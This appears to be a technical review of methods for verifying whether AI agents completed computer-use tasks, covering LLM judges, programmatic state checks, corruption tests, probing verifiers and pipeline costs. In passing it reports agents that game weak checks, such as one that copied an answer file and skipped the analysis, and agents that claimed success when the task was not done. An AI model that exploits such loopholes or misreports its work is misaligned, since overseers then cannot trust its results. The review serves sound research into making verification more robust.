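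The model affected both the number and kind of mistakes. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five existing methods judged wrongly. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 shared errors were false rejections. In one case, the agent created a folder and then moved to another screen, and the judges rejected the run because they relied too heavily on the last screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 shared errors were false acceptances. In one of these, the judges accepted a car park near the user when the task asked for the nearest one.

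Some errors came from hidden state. An agent typed a note into a text editor but never saved it, and judges accepted the run because the filename and text were on the screen. A judge that could query the phone's storage would have found no file.

A developer can also make judging stricter by combining judges and requiring more of them to agree. With GPT-5-mini, accepting a run when at least three of the six methods voted for success gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five votes gave 95.1% precision and 67.4% recall, which works out to about 4% false acceptances and 33% false rejections. These error rates are close to the Universal Verifier's, although the tasks were different. Developers who are willing to discard a third of their successful runs may therefore get some of the Universal Verifier's benefit by combining judges.

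How strict a judge should be depends on its use. Across the 30 judges, precision had no correlation with how well a judge ranked agents, while accuracy and other measures that count both false positives and false negatives predicted it well. For training, Wang, Gu and colleagues compared two judges that were both 88.8% accurate, GPT-5.2 with 93.7% precision and Qwen with 80.2%. The agent trained with GPT-5.2's verdicts peaked at a 42.6% success rate on the easier tasks, compared with 39.9% for the agent trained with Qwen's. But on the full set of tasks, the two agents were tied at the end of training.

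Both did worse than an agent rewarded by a program that checked the phone's actual state. That agent reached 54.6%, but the same program also scored the final test, so the agent had trained on the criteria used to test it. Even so, the program had the highest precision of the four reward sources against human labels, at 98.6%.

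## Programmatic checks on the end result: OpenComputer and Scale AI's corruption test

The most precise reward source in the phone experiment was a program that read the phone's stored state. An end-state check like this tests what the application stored and ignores the steps the agent took. Because the check never clicks anything, a renamed button can't cause the false rejections it can cause in replay. AutoWebWorld's goal predicates also ignore the agent's steps, though according to the published description they apply to the FSM, not to the site's own data.

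Because these checks test only the end result, the same check can grade agents that work in completely different ways. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 desktop tasks with programmatic checks. On 343 of them, it compares agents that use the mouse and keyboard with an agent that types commands in a terminal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% with the mouse and keyboard and 67.2% with commands. A replay filter could not compare the two fairly, since the two kinds of run have no clicks in common.

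Checking only the end result also lets some cheating through. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a post by the training-data company Scale AI, describes an agent that had to write two financial risk reports. It found the file with the expected answers, extracted its text and copied it. The reports passed, and only the trajectory showed that the agent had skipped the analysis.

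### How OpenComputer reads an application

Desktop applications store their data in different places, so OpenComputer gives each application its own inspection endpoints. An endpoint is a small command that reads one part of the application's state and returns it as structured data. It may use a browser's debugging interface or LibreOffice's programming interface, query a settings database, or open the saved file. A coding agent writes about 18 endpoints for each of the 33 applications and tests them on the running software with cases that should pass and cases that should fail.

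Each task has a checklist, with 6.9 items on average. In one task, the agent must create a collection called Papers in Zotero, a reference manager, with a collection called Vision inside it and one called Object Detection inside Vision. Three of the listed checks confirm that the collections exist, and two confirm that Vision and Object Detection are each directly inside the right parent. An agent that created all three side by side would pass three of those five. The reward is the share of checks that pass, but a task counts as completed only if all of them pass.

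Programmatic checks catch only the errors they test for. One task in MuseScore, a program for writing sheet music, is to arrange a piano piece for four instruments, with every note of the viola and cello parts specified. The checks that Wei and colleagues list require at least 52 notes, exactly the number in a correct score, but none of them compares pitches. They list only representative checks, so an unlisted check may compare them. If not, 52 notes with the wrong pitches would pass.

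### Repairing the checks

Generated checks contain bugs, and OpenComputer tests for them by comparing each check with an LLM judge. A strong agent first attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks per application, and the system saves the final state of every run. The judge and the check then evaluate each checklist item separately. Where they disagree, a further step determines which is wrong. If that step finds the check at fault, a coding agent may rewrite the check up to three times, but it can't change the task or the recorded state.

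One such task used darktable, a photo editor. The agent imported three pictures, tagged each "batch_processed" and assigned star ratings. The judge accepted all ten items, while the check rejected the four that concerned the tag. The check looked for tags in `library.db`, but darktable now stores them in `data.db`. As with a broken selector, the work was correct but the verifier used an outdated location. After the repair, the check accepted all ten items.

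In 450 such runs, the check and the judge disagreed on 159. The system attributed 76 of these disagreements to errors in the check and repaired 68. In a separate comparison, the repairs raised the checks' agreement with human verdicts from 85.2% to 94.1%.

This method finds only the errors that the two verifiers disagree on. If both accept a spreadsheet with a wrong total, the coding agent doesn't repair the check. The judge's mistakes can also end up in the checks, because the agent keeps rewriting a disputed check until it matches the judge. The higher agreement with people suggests that the repairs did more good than harm.

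### The comparison on 120 trajectories

Human annotators judged 120 completed trajectories. The repaired checks agreed with the human verdict on 113 of them, and an LLM judge agreed on 95. The gap was much smaller on single checklist items, where the checks agreed with the annotators 97.3% of the time and the LLM judge 92.2%. The gap is wider on whole tasks because one wrong item can change the verdict.

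The judge went wrong on a spreadsheet task that asked the agent to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells. The agent typed "alpha beta" into one cell, which looks almost the same as the correct result in a screenshot with thin grid lines. The programmatic check reads the workbook and finds too much text in one cell and none in the other.

Wei and colleagues designed the tasks, the checklists and the checks that outperformed the judge. The judge and the annotators used the same checklists, so the item-level figures measure how well each method marks an item, not whether a checklist omits something the user asked for. The result also depends heavily on the repairs, since the checks led the judge by only about six percentage points before them and by 15 afterwards. The published figures give only overall agreement, without separating false acceptances from false rejections.

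### Selected values and committed values

Even a check that reads the application's state can read the wrong part of it. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 2,910 short tasks built around single interface elements such as date pickers and sliders. In one task, the page shows three similar tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the invoices to late payments in euros and click "Apply". If it selects both values and stops, the menus display "Late" and "EUR", but the table is still unfiltered.

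ComponentBench therefore tests the committed value, meaning the one in effect, rather than a value the agent has only selected. The check for this task requires both filters to be active on the invoices table after the agent clicks that table's "Apply" button. It also requires the other two tables to be unfiltered, which catches one kind of unrequested change.

Agents often omit the final click that commits or confirms a task. Guan and colleagues used a rule-based program to sort 8,864 failed runs by cause, and it attributed 11.6% to a missing commit or confirmation. When a language model sorted 2,752 failed runs from a single agent, the share was 20.0%. A check that read the menus could accept many of these runs, and so could a replay filter.

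ComponentBench's checks read the state of the page. On a real shopping site, that wouldn't be enough, because a page can display a change that the server later refuses. After the agent stops, OpenComputer's test program tries to save the file in applications where saving matters before running the checks, so an agent that left a note unsaved, as in the phone case, could pass.

A check can also rely on the agent's conversation when it should read stored data. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, give an example from a simulated bank, where the agent had to verify a customer's identity. Proper verification leaves a record in the database. A check written by an ordinary coding agent accepted either that record or a conversation in which the customer had supplied a date of birth, so it passed a run with no record. Veritas, a system for generating checks, instructs the coding agent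 to base the result on stored data wherever that data can settle the question, and its check rejected the run.

### VeriEnv and the tasks it leaves out

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) applies programmatic checks to websites. In its system, VeriEnv, a coding agent rebuilds a real site from screenshots, including its server code and database. The agent also writes a small library of functions for querying the database. A language model then writes tasks for the site, each with a program that uses these functions to compute the answer. One task asks for the name and price of the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio. The program runs the same search and stores the first result's name and price as the expected answer.

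VeriEnv has 149 sites and 7,400 tasks. Annotators examined a sample of 30 tasks and found that 90% could be completed, but the check was correct for only 76%. The most common fault was that resetting a site filled it with new random data, so the stored answer no longer applied. Chae and colleagues print the Columbus task twice with different answers, "Reed-Hill Apartments" and "The Charles at Bexley", which is what such a reset would produce. Rerunning the answer program after each reset would fix this.

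The checks also test less than database access would allow. For all 30 example tasks in the paper's appendix, they cover only the text of the agent's answer. One task on the Best Buy clone asks the agent to sign in, save two specific products and report how many saved items there are. The check accepts the answer "2", so an agent that saved the wrong products, or none, could pass by replying "2". Another check is too loose about wording, unlike the Acadia rule, which was too strict. It looks for "2" anywhere in the answer, so if it simply searches the text, it would also accept "12".

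The data was still useful for training. Chae and colleagues kept the runs that passed and trained two small models on them. Of 165 WebArena tasks, one model went from completing 13 to 23 and the other from 5 to 21.

A task is valid in VeriEnv only if its program produces a well-defined result. The project page, also titled *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), adds that the system automatically removes tasks that would need an LLM judge. In the shirt shop, it would keep "How much is the cheapest blue shirt?" but remove "Find a shirt that goes with a grey suit" and "Write a polite complaint about the late delivery". People often make requests like the last two, and a model trained only on VeriEnv would get no practice at them. As with the broken "Cancel order" button in replay, a benchmark with the same restriction wouldn't reveal the gap.

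Most of the exclusion probably happens before the filter runs. VeriEnv tells its language model to consult the library of functions when inventing tasks, so the model is unlikely to propose one that those functions can't check. That would explain why VeriEnv ends up with an average of 49.5 of the 50 tasks it requests per site. OpenComputer reduces this bias by having its model propose realistic goals without seeing the endpoints, then adding an endpoint where one is missing. It still discards goals whose result no program can inspect, and it left 17 finished tasks out of the benchmark because at least one requirement in each had to be checked on screen, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes.

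The 113 matches out of 120 are limited evidence because these exclusions left only tasks suited to programmatic checks. On the grey-suit task, a program has nothing to look up, and a judge with a 20% error rate may be the best verifier available.

### Scale AI's corruption test

Developers commonly test a new check by running it on a reference answer, which is finished work they know to be correct. Shi and colleagues had coding models generate 603 checks for office tasks in fields such as finance, law and engineering, and the reference answers got full marks on all of them. This is weak evidence that the checks work, because a check that accepts every file would also pass the test.

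The researchers then took the deliverables from 38 tasks and changed the most important number in each, an error that would make a real financial memo useless. None of the 38 failed. In 25 cases, the score stayed at 1.0. In the other 13, a check detected the error but lowered the total score by just 0.4–10.7%.

These two groups have different faults. For the 25, no part of the check depended on the correct value of the number. A check might confirm that a memo has a section on revenue and that the section contains a figure, without comparing the figure with anything. For the 13, the fault was in how the check combined its items. A weighted average has the form

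score = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if item i passes and 0 if it fails, and wᵢ is the item's weight. A failed item costs only its share of the total weight. A loss of 0.4% means that the items affected by the wrong number carried one part in 250 of the weight, and a loss of 10.7% means about one part in nine.

Shi and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to run a corruption test on every new check, which means damaging a correct answer on purpose and confirming that the score drops. The second is to make the essential facts hard conditions, which they call gates. The score is then

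score = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₖ × (weighted average)

where each gate g is 1 or 0, so one failed gate brings the total to zero. Suppose a check on the shirt order has ten items with equal weights, and the order's existence, the colour and the size are gates.

| Run | Weighted average | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blue shirt in size L | 0.9 | 0 |
| Blue shirt in size M, delivery note missing | 0.9 | 0.9 |

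The average is the same whether the size is wrong or the note is missing. Keeping it alongside the gates still gives partial credit for less important details, which helps in reinforcement learning.

The gates alone would have fixed only the 13. In the other 25 cases, someone first has to write the missing item, and the corruption test shows where one is needed. The number of corrupted deliverables the checks accept also depends on the pass mark. If only a score of 1.0 counts as success, they wrongly accepted 25 of 38, or 66%. If 0.8 is enough, they accepted all 38. OpenComputer avoids the averaging problem when it counts completed tasks, because it requires every item to pass. Its training reward is still a plain average, so a run that gets one item in seven wrong gets 86% of the reward, however important that item is.

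A corruption test can also raise false alarms, because not every change makes an answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues damaged or shortened correct solutions on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and the official tests still accepted 44 of 133. A review found that 34 of these still met every requirement, some because the removed lines had only printed messages, while the other ten exposed gaps in the tests. Scale's changes were easier to interpret, since a memo with the wrong headline figure is clearly wrong.

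Scale has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells training data and uses the post to promote its method of building verifiers, which combines expert-written rubrics, programs, judges and corruption tests. However, the checks that failed came from Scale's own pipeline, which makes the result more credible than if they had come from a competitor's. There is less evidence that the remedy works, because the post gives no results for repaired versions of the 38 checks.

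Scale also reports that its programs and its judge agreed on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed. This means the programs rarely rejected what the judge accepted, but it doesn't show whether they are too lenient, because the figure leaves out the items that the judge had failed.

### Checks that are too strict

Generated checks can also be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, the checks that Veritas generated accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, or about 15 of 33. Some required details that the task had left open. The result probably differs from Scale's because Veritas writes each check without seeing a correct answer, so it can't test whether a requirement is too narrow. Scale tested its checks on the reference answers, which exposes checks that reject those answers but not checks that are too lenient.

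Hand-written checks have both problems. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 runs that the state checks of OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, had marked as failures, and found that 8 had solved the task in a way the checks didn't allow for. Two more had failed because the task was broken. One task required a battery percentage from a virtual machine that has no battery. The audit included only runs marked as failures, so it doesn't measure how many bad runs the checks accepted. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, spent more than 400 hours checking the benchmark before its release and still collected about 300 reports of problems afterwards.

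The lab's successor benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. It scores the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, and a model decides 11.5% of the total score. Two people solve every task before release, and reviewers look for correct work that loses points and shortcuts that earn points.

Shi and colleagues criticise two of these tasks. In one, the agent reads emails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist from ten files. The grader makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. They also object that a leading model scored 0 on this task while two weaker models scored 1. This alone doesn't prove that the grader is wrong, since the weaker models may have compiled the right checklist. In the other task, the agent schedules a meeting, and a small difference in formatting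 or time reduces the score to 0, the same as for an agent that did nothing. Two tasks out of 108 don't show how common such problems are.

Requiring every checkpoint to pass can fail correct work, for the same reason that long trajectories fail replay. If each of 27 checkpoints wrongly fails 1% of correct work, and the errors are independent, about 24% of perfect runs are marked as failures. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts results by this strict measure. The best agent in the original paper completed 20.6% of the tasks by this measure, while its average partial score was 54.8%. Unfinished work probably explains most of the difference, but the calculation is a reason to reserve hard gates for the few facts that would make the result useless if wrong.

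### Repeatability and correctness

The same Scale post reports that Scale's own LLM judge gave three identical copies of one file scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a program gave all three the same score. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which a model grades every answer. When they submitted the same answers twice, with the model's randomness setting at zero, the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

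A program avoids this problem, but its verdict can be wrong every time. The 25 checks that missed the corrupted number would give the same file 1.0 on every run. The darktable check would have rejected the tag on every correct run, and VeriEnv's checks were wrong for about a quarter of the sampled tasks even though they follow fixed rules. Testing whether a check is correct, and not just repeatable, requires work that someone already knows to be right or wrong.

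Like retries in replay, taking the majority vote of five runs of an inconsistent judge reduces only random errors. It doesn't correct a tendency to believe confident agents. Rerunning a programmatic check on the same state adds no information.

Repeatability makes a check's errors easier to fix. The developer can keep the final state of a wrongly judged run, correct the check and rerun it on the same data, as OpenComputer did with darktable. If a judge's verdict changes after someone edits its instructions, the edit may have worked, or the verdict may have varied by chance.

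In reinforcement learning, an agent can exploit a checker's repeatable mistakes more easily than its random ones. Zhang and colleagues found 23 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, where a correct run leaves the database unchanged and the official check covers only the database. An agent that does nothing therefore gets full marks on these tasks every time.

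## VeriCUA: judges that inspect the environment themselves

A fixed check covers only what somebody thought to test before the run. A passive judge needs no such preparation, but it can use only the record of the run. This limit also applies to the Universal Verifier, the strongest passive judge in its own comparison. If no screenshot shows the shirt's size, a passive judge has to guess or reject the run. Another kind of verifier takes over the environment after the agent finishes and looks for the missing evidence. In the shirt shop, it could open the order history and read the size.

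The simplest judge of this kind needs only a prompt and some tools. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, tells the model that a previous agent claimed to have completed the task and asks it to check the environment's current state before answering pass or fail.

### VAGEN: screenshots before probing

Inspecting the environment is slow, so it makes sense to check the record of the agent's run first. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang et al., 2026) presents VAGEN, a verifier that works in three stages. It starts with the task, the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that leaves out the agent's plans. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it opens earlier screenshots. It probes the environment, using shell commands, Python or the mouse and keyboard, only if those screenshots aren't enough either.

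In one desktop task, the agent had to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. It opened the menu and clicked the switch, but the menu closed before the screen showed any change. The agent still reported success. VAGEN found nothing decisive in the screenshots, so it opened the menu and saw that the switch was still off.

On 361 OSWorld desktop tasks, VAGEN agreed with human verdicts on 92.9% of runs. The best passive judge in the comparison reached 84.7%, and ProRe, an earlier system that also probes, reached 87.3%. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against OSWorld's own test scripts, VAGEN's accuracy was only 83.1%, largely because the scripts rejected 34 runs that two annotators both accepted. The next table uses the scripts as the reference, so its accuracy figures are too low, but it shows what each part of VAGEN contributes.

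| Version of VAGEN | Accuracy | Steps per run | Screenshots per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.1% | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| No access to the environment | 78.5% | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| No access to earlier screenshots | 80.5% | 21.3 | 18.4 |
| All tools, but no fixed order | 80.8% | 16.7 | 13.4 |

Access to the environment adds 4.6 points and nearly triples the number of steps. The fixed order improves accuracy but saves no steps here, although it saved two per run with a weaker agent. Without the earlier screenshots, VAGEN probes more and is still less accurate, so the screenshots are useful even when the environment is available.

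### Google's VeriCUA: explore, then write the requirements

Two papers from October 2026 use the name VeriCUA for different systems. One comes from Google and the University of Hong Kong. The other, from Southwest Jiaotong University, Tsinghua University and others, trains a small model to direct the probing of the environment. They appear below as Google's VeriCUA and the trained VeriCUA.

Google's *VeriCUA* first finds out which applications are present and where they keep their data. It then lists the task's requirements and chooses how to check each one. OpenComputer's darktable check failed because it read an outdated database file. A verifier that looks at the files first is less likely to make this mistake.

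The verifier must cite an actual tool call for every finding. It can use the agent's claim to have finished as a hint about where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. One reading of stored data is enough to prove that, while marking a requirement as unmet takes two separate refutations. The run succeeds if all essential requirements are met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise, the verifier abstains.

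In one phone task, the user wanted one video and the agent recorded three. Two simpler verifiers accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra videos in the phone's media store. VeriCUA records what is in storage before the agent starts so that it can tell new files from old ones.

Google's researchers tested VeriCUA on graphical-interface tasks on phones (AndroidWorld), on desktops (OSWorld) and in scientific software (ScienceBoard). They treated the benchmarks' official checks as ground truth. One baseline was a judge that sees only the final screenshot, which is much weaker than the passive judges in the last comparison. The other was a program that a model writes for each task without first exploring the application. The table gives "right", "wrong" and "abstained" as shares of all runs, calculated from the published rates.

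| Tasks | VeriCUA's reported accuracy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Screenshot judge: right | Generated program: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 90.5% | 78% | 4% | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 79.5% | 69% | 9% | 22% | 73% | 76% |
| ScienceBoard | 86.4% | 64% | 6% | 30% | 72% | 77% |

VeriCUA gives no more correct verdicts than a judge that sees one screenshot. Its advantage is that it gives far fewer wrong ones.

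### How abstaining flatters accuracy

The reported accuracy counts every abstention as a verdict of "failed", so VeriCUA is scored as correct when it abstains on a run that did fail. This makes the reported accuracy higher than the share of right verdicts. On ScienceBoard, where the agent failed 76% of its runs, a verifier that always abstained would score 76%, more than the screenshot judge.

The paper also reports 95.1% accuracy on AndroidWorld, counting only decided runs. This number makes the verifier look better than it is in another way, because the verifier determines which runs are excluded by leaving them undecided. The accuracy means little without the decision rate, which the paper also gives.

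Abstaining is useful when collecting training data, because a developer can discard the undecided runs and lose only some good examples. On AndroidWorld, the published rates imply that VeriCUA accepted 29 of 33 successful runs and abstained on the other four. On OSWorld, it accepted 28 failed runs, or 13.9%, about half the rate of either baseline. The researchers attribute about 18 of these to errors in the official checks, which would put the real rate nearer 5%.

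VeriCUA's abstentions make a benchmark score depend on how they are counted. The agent's success rate on OSWorld was 44.3% according to the official checks. Counting VeriCUA's abstentions as failures gives about 39%, and leaving them out gives about 50%. A person could review the undecided fifth, which is much less work than reviewing everything.

A verifier abstains more often when it has less access to the environment. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA decided 82% of the runs when it could use the graphical interface and read files and databases, but only 45% when it could use the interface alone. This limits the verification of runs on someone else's website, where the verifier can't read the database.

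VeriCUA loses most of its advantage when it has only recordings to inspect. On 715 recorded WebArena runs, it was 82.7% accurate, compared with 81.3% for the best passive judge using the same model, a difference of about ten runs. In 23% of cases the recording was inconclusive, and VeriCUA fell back on an ordinary judge's first impression instead of abstaining. It used between 150,000 and 208,000 tokens per run. With live access to the phone, it needed about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated program.

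### The trained VeriCUA: learning what to check

A verifier with full access to the environment can still check the wrong thing. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, as the judge, requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained *VeriCUA* looked for a slide without notes, and one was enough to fail the run.

This system splits the work between two models. A small judge reads the record, writes the criteria and decides whether it needs more evidence. If it does, a second model called the probe operates the interface for up to 15 steps and reports back. The judge can request two such rounds. Training changes only the judge, using these rewards:

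| Verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Undecided | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Let p be the judge's chance of being right from the record alone, and q its chance after probing. The expected rewards are

without probing: p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7

after probing: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

Even if probing always revealed the truth (q = 1), it would raise the judge's expected reward only when p is below about 82%. The judge therefore learns to probe when it is unsure. It also learns not to abstain, because abstaining is penalized more heavily than a wrong answer. This VeriCUA therefore handles uncertainty in the opposite way from Google's.

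The next table shows how often each verifier agreed with the benchmarks' checks. All three sets of tasks use a graphical interface, but only the last uses websites.

| Verifier | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified Hard (web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained VeriCUA, 4 billion parameters | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |
| Same model, untrained | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, with examples | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
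| VAGEN, using the same untrained model | 65.3% | 70.3% | 56.3% |

The judge was trained only on OSWorld, where it gained eight points. On the web tasks it gained only about one point, and 62.8% is too low to rely on for certification. VAGEN's 65.3% is far below the 92.9% that Cui and colleagues measured with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The studies used different runs and labels, but a verifier that plans its own investigation evidently needs either a strong model or special training.

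The trained judge used 48% to 60% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with examples, not counting the tokens used by the judges themselves. On OSWorld, its agreement was 74.1% when it could not probe and 82.0% when it could.

The researchers then used the trained judge's verdicts to train an agent, which solved 132 of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, up from 123 before training. Training with the untrained judge's verdicts raised the number to 128. The trained judge sent out the probe in only 4.3% of its training runs with the agent, so nearly all the rewards came from reading the record.

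### What probing can disturb

A verifier that can click can also change what it is supposed to inspect. If the task was to leave an email marked as unread, a probe that opens the email will mark it as read. The trained VeriCUA relies on instructions that forbid its probe to edit, send or buy anything. VAGEN's read-only mode combines instructions with a second model that screens the verifier's actions. Google's VeriCUA has a stricter safeguard for its live checks, allowing only a fixed list of reading commands and comparing the relevant stored data before and after. It reads the clipboard last because doing so disturbs the screen.

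The environment also has to stay available after the run. Google's system saves a snapshot of the phone and can restore it in about 15 seconds, so several checks can start from the same state. Cui and colleagues describe snapshots of full desktop machines as slow and expensive to store. The alternative is to repeat the agent's actions, which has all the problems of replay. *VeriCUA*'s researchers tested the trained version this way and kept only runs that gave the same result in six repetitions, so its accuracy may be lower on less stable runs.

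On a live site, the facts can change before the probe runs. Suppose the agent correctly reports that a shirt costs $20, and the shop raises the price to $25 ten minutes later. A probe that relies on the current page will reject a good run. The screenshot from the time of the run is better evidence, which is another reason to read the record first. The order history would still be useful, but the probe would need to be logged in to the user's account. The experiments ran mostly on virtual machines, phone emulators and self-hosted sites, so they don't measure the error rate for this problem.

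### Sauron: small queries over a saved copy

Inspecting a saved copy of the final state avoids most of these risks. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* with Sauron, a verifier from Scale AI. In their main test, agents call software tools in a simulated personal-data environment rather than operating screens, and handle requests such as auditing the user's subscriptions.

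Sauron keeps the state and the log of the run outside the model's context and retrieves small excerpts. A search returns 20 matches by default, and no response exceeds 24,000 characters. In one run, the agent had to update a report on the user's spending. Sauron found an Amazon total of $1,147 in the report, then searched the log and found that the account data gave $1,832.48. Before such a finding can support a verdict, a program compares exact values with the source. If the finding needs interpretation, a separate model call, which is given only the claim and the cited passage, checks it.

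On 100 runs with 2,586 human-labelled criteria, Sauron scored an F1 of 0.96 at finding unmet criteria, and Gandalf, the strongest baseline, scored 0.92. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Grading all 100 runs cost $297.69 with Sauron and $388.25 with Gandalf, or roughly $3 and $4 per run.

Part of Sauron's lead comes from its access to the log, which Gandalf normally lacks. The lead was 0.07 on criteria about the agent's actions and 0.03 on criteria about the result. But access doesn't explain all of it, because Sauron also did better in a test where Gandalf was given the full log. In that test, which used deliberately inserted faults, Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs, while Gandalf detected 74% and raised false alarms on 7%.

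The small queries reduce cost but don't improve accuracy. Putting the whole log into the model's context raised F1 by 0.01 and tripled the cost. Skipping the check on each claim lowered F1 by 0.03 and made Sauron 40% cheaper, a trade-off some developers might accept. Small queries help less when the task is to find any error in a log, because the verifier may have to read the whole log. On one such benchmark, Sauron cost $841 and Gandalf $441.

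If Sauron can't decide whether a criterion is met, it marks it as unmet rather than abstaining. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 of its disagreements with the human labels, and all but three were about how to read the criterion, not about the evidence. Better access to the shop's database would not settle questions of interpretation, such as whether navy counts as blue.

### SynWeaver: cheap filters before a model

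At a few dollars or a hundred seconds per run, it would be wasteful to investigate runs that are obviously broken. Wang, Hao and Yang (2026), in *SynWeaver*, put simple programs first. Their pipeline collects training runs on the five WebArena sites, and three checks then read each finished record without opening a browser:

- The run ends with an explicit completion action.
- It isn't empty, stayed within the step limit and caused no error in the environment.
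- It doesn't go round in circles. A run fails if one repeated sequence of actions takes up more than 40% of it, or if the sequence repeats at least four times in a row after its first appearance.

Runs that pass go straight into the training set. The others go to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tries to repair them by rewriting the task, deleting or reordering steps, revising the reasoning or adding a missing ending. The repaired record must pass the same checks.

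The filter kept 822 of 826 candidates. It removes more when the collected runs are worse. It kept 90.6% on the same tasks with a comparison method that corrected the task and the trajectory separately.

A small open model trained on SynWeaver's data completed 45 of 226 WebArena tasks, compared with 33 without the checks and repairs. Four discarded runs can hardly explain a 12-task difference, so if the effect is real, most of it must come from the repairs. Wang and colleagues don't report how many runs the model repaired or which checks those runs had failed.

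Like a replay filter, the three checks would accept a completed order for a size L shirt, so that run would never be sent to the repair model. A developer who wants verified data should first use the programs to discard runs that crashed or looped, then send the runs that pass to the model.

The repairs can also introduce errors. If the model deletes the step that selects size M, the record describes a run that never happened, and the pipeline doesn't replay the repaired run. Replaying it would expose the mistake if the shop requires a size before adding a shirt to the cart.

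## FaraGen and AutoWebWorld: what a verified trajectory costs

Checking runs with free programs before sending them to a paid judge saves much money only if judging is expensive compared with running the agent. In the two web-agent pipelines that publish separate figures for each, nearly all the money goes on the agents' attempts.

### FaraGen: attempts on live sites and three judges

*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, November 2025) describes FaraGen, a Microsoft pipeline that produces verified trajectories for about $1 each. FaraGen supplied the training data for the Fara-7B agent, whose runs were later used to test the Universal Verifier.

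Language models first propose tasks for live websites. Each task must be specific, achievable without logging in and possible to verify. Before the researchers enforced these rules, up to 29% of the tasks were impossible to complete or to check. Two agents then attempt each task. The Orchestrator plans and checks every step, and the WebSurfer operates the browser. They must stop before any step that needs the user's permission, such as paying. In the shirt shop, a successful run would normally end at the checkout with a blue M in the cart and no order placed.

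Three LLM judges then examine each finished run:

- The alignment verifier reads only text. It decides whether the actions and the answer fit the task, for instance whether the agent ended up at the address of the right product.
- The rubric verifier writes a list of criteria, awards points and passes runs that score above 80%. It sees the trajectory while it writes the criteria, a practice that Rosset and colleagues later dropped.
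- The multimodal verifier picks the most informative screenshots and compares the agent's answer with them. It can catch an invented calorie count for a smoothie recipe.

The next table shows what happened to the attempts, as shares of all attempts. Some rows use Browserbase, a service that manages browser sessions.

| Tasks | Stopped by an error | Finished or over budget | Accepted by the judges | Average actions in accepted runs |
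|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites from the ClueWeb22 list | 54% | 46% | 43% | 5 |
| Random sites from the Tranco list | 79% | 21% | 16% | 6 |
| Buying one item | 75% | 25% | 9% | 10 |
| Buying one item, with Browserbase | 55% | 44% | 35% | 11 |
| Flights | 84% | 16% | 3% | 21 |
| Flights, with Browserbase | 78% | 22% | 11% | 25 |
| Shopping lists of 3–7 items | 64% | 35% | 21% | 51 |

Most attempts fail before a judge is involved. On the ClueWeb22 sites, errors stopped 54% of attempts, and the judges and the budget limit together removed only another 3%. On flight tasks without Browserbase, 16% of attempts got past the errors and only 3% were accepted. Another filter removes runs in which the agent kept repeating itself, including as many as 25% of the completed shopping-list runs.

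Awadallah and colleagues report that FaraGen's judges agreed with people on 83.3% of runs. They put the judges' false positives at 16.7% and their false negatives at 18.4%. If these rates are the share of failed runs accepted and the share of successful runs rejected in the same set, the three numbers are compatible only if at most about 6% of the runs succeeded. They fit better if 16.7% is the share of accepted runs that had failed. Rosset, who also worked on the FaraGen paper, used "false positive rate" in a similar way when rechecking AgentRewardBench with colleagues. On that reading, about half of the runs succeeded and FaraGen's precision is 83%.

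### How much of the dollar is verification

Awadallah and colleagues give the cost per trajectory for three choices of model. The three judges appear together here.

| Model | Orchestrator | WebSurfer | Three judges | Total, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | $0.32 | $0.25 | $0.02 | $0.59 |
| o3 | $0.58 | $0.45 | $0.05 | $1.08 |
| GPT-5 | $0.57 | $0.37 | $0.05 | $1.00 |

Verification is about five cents of the GPT-5 dollar. Removing the judges entirely would save 5%, and tripling what they cost would add 10%.

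The one-dollar figure is rough. The researchers counted the tokens in 600 runs that used o4-mini throughout, then applied the other models' prices to those counts. These runs averaged 19 steps, while the 145,603 trajectories in the finished dataset average 6.9, so a typical trajectory in the dataset probably cost well under a dollar to run.

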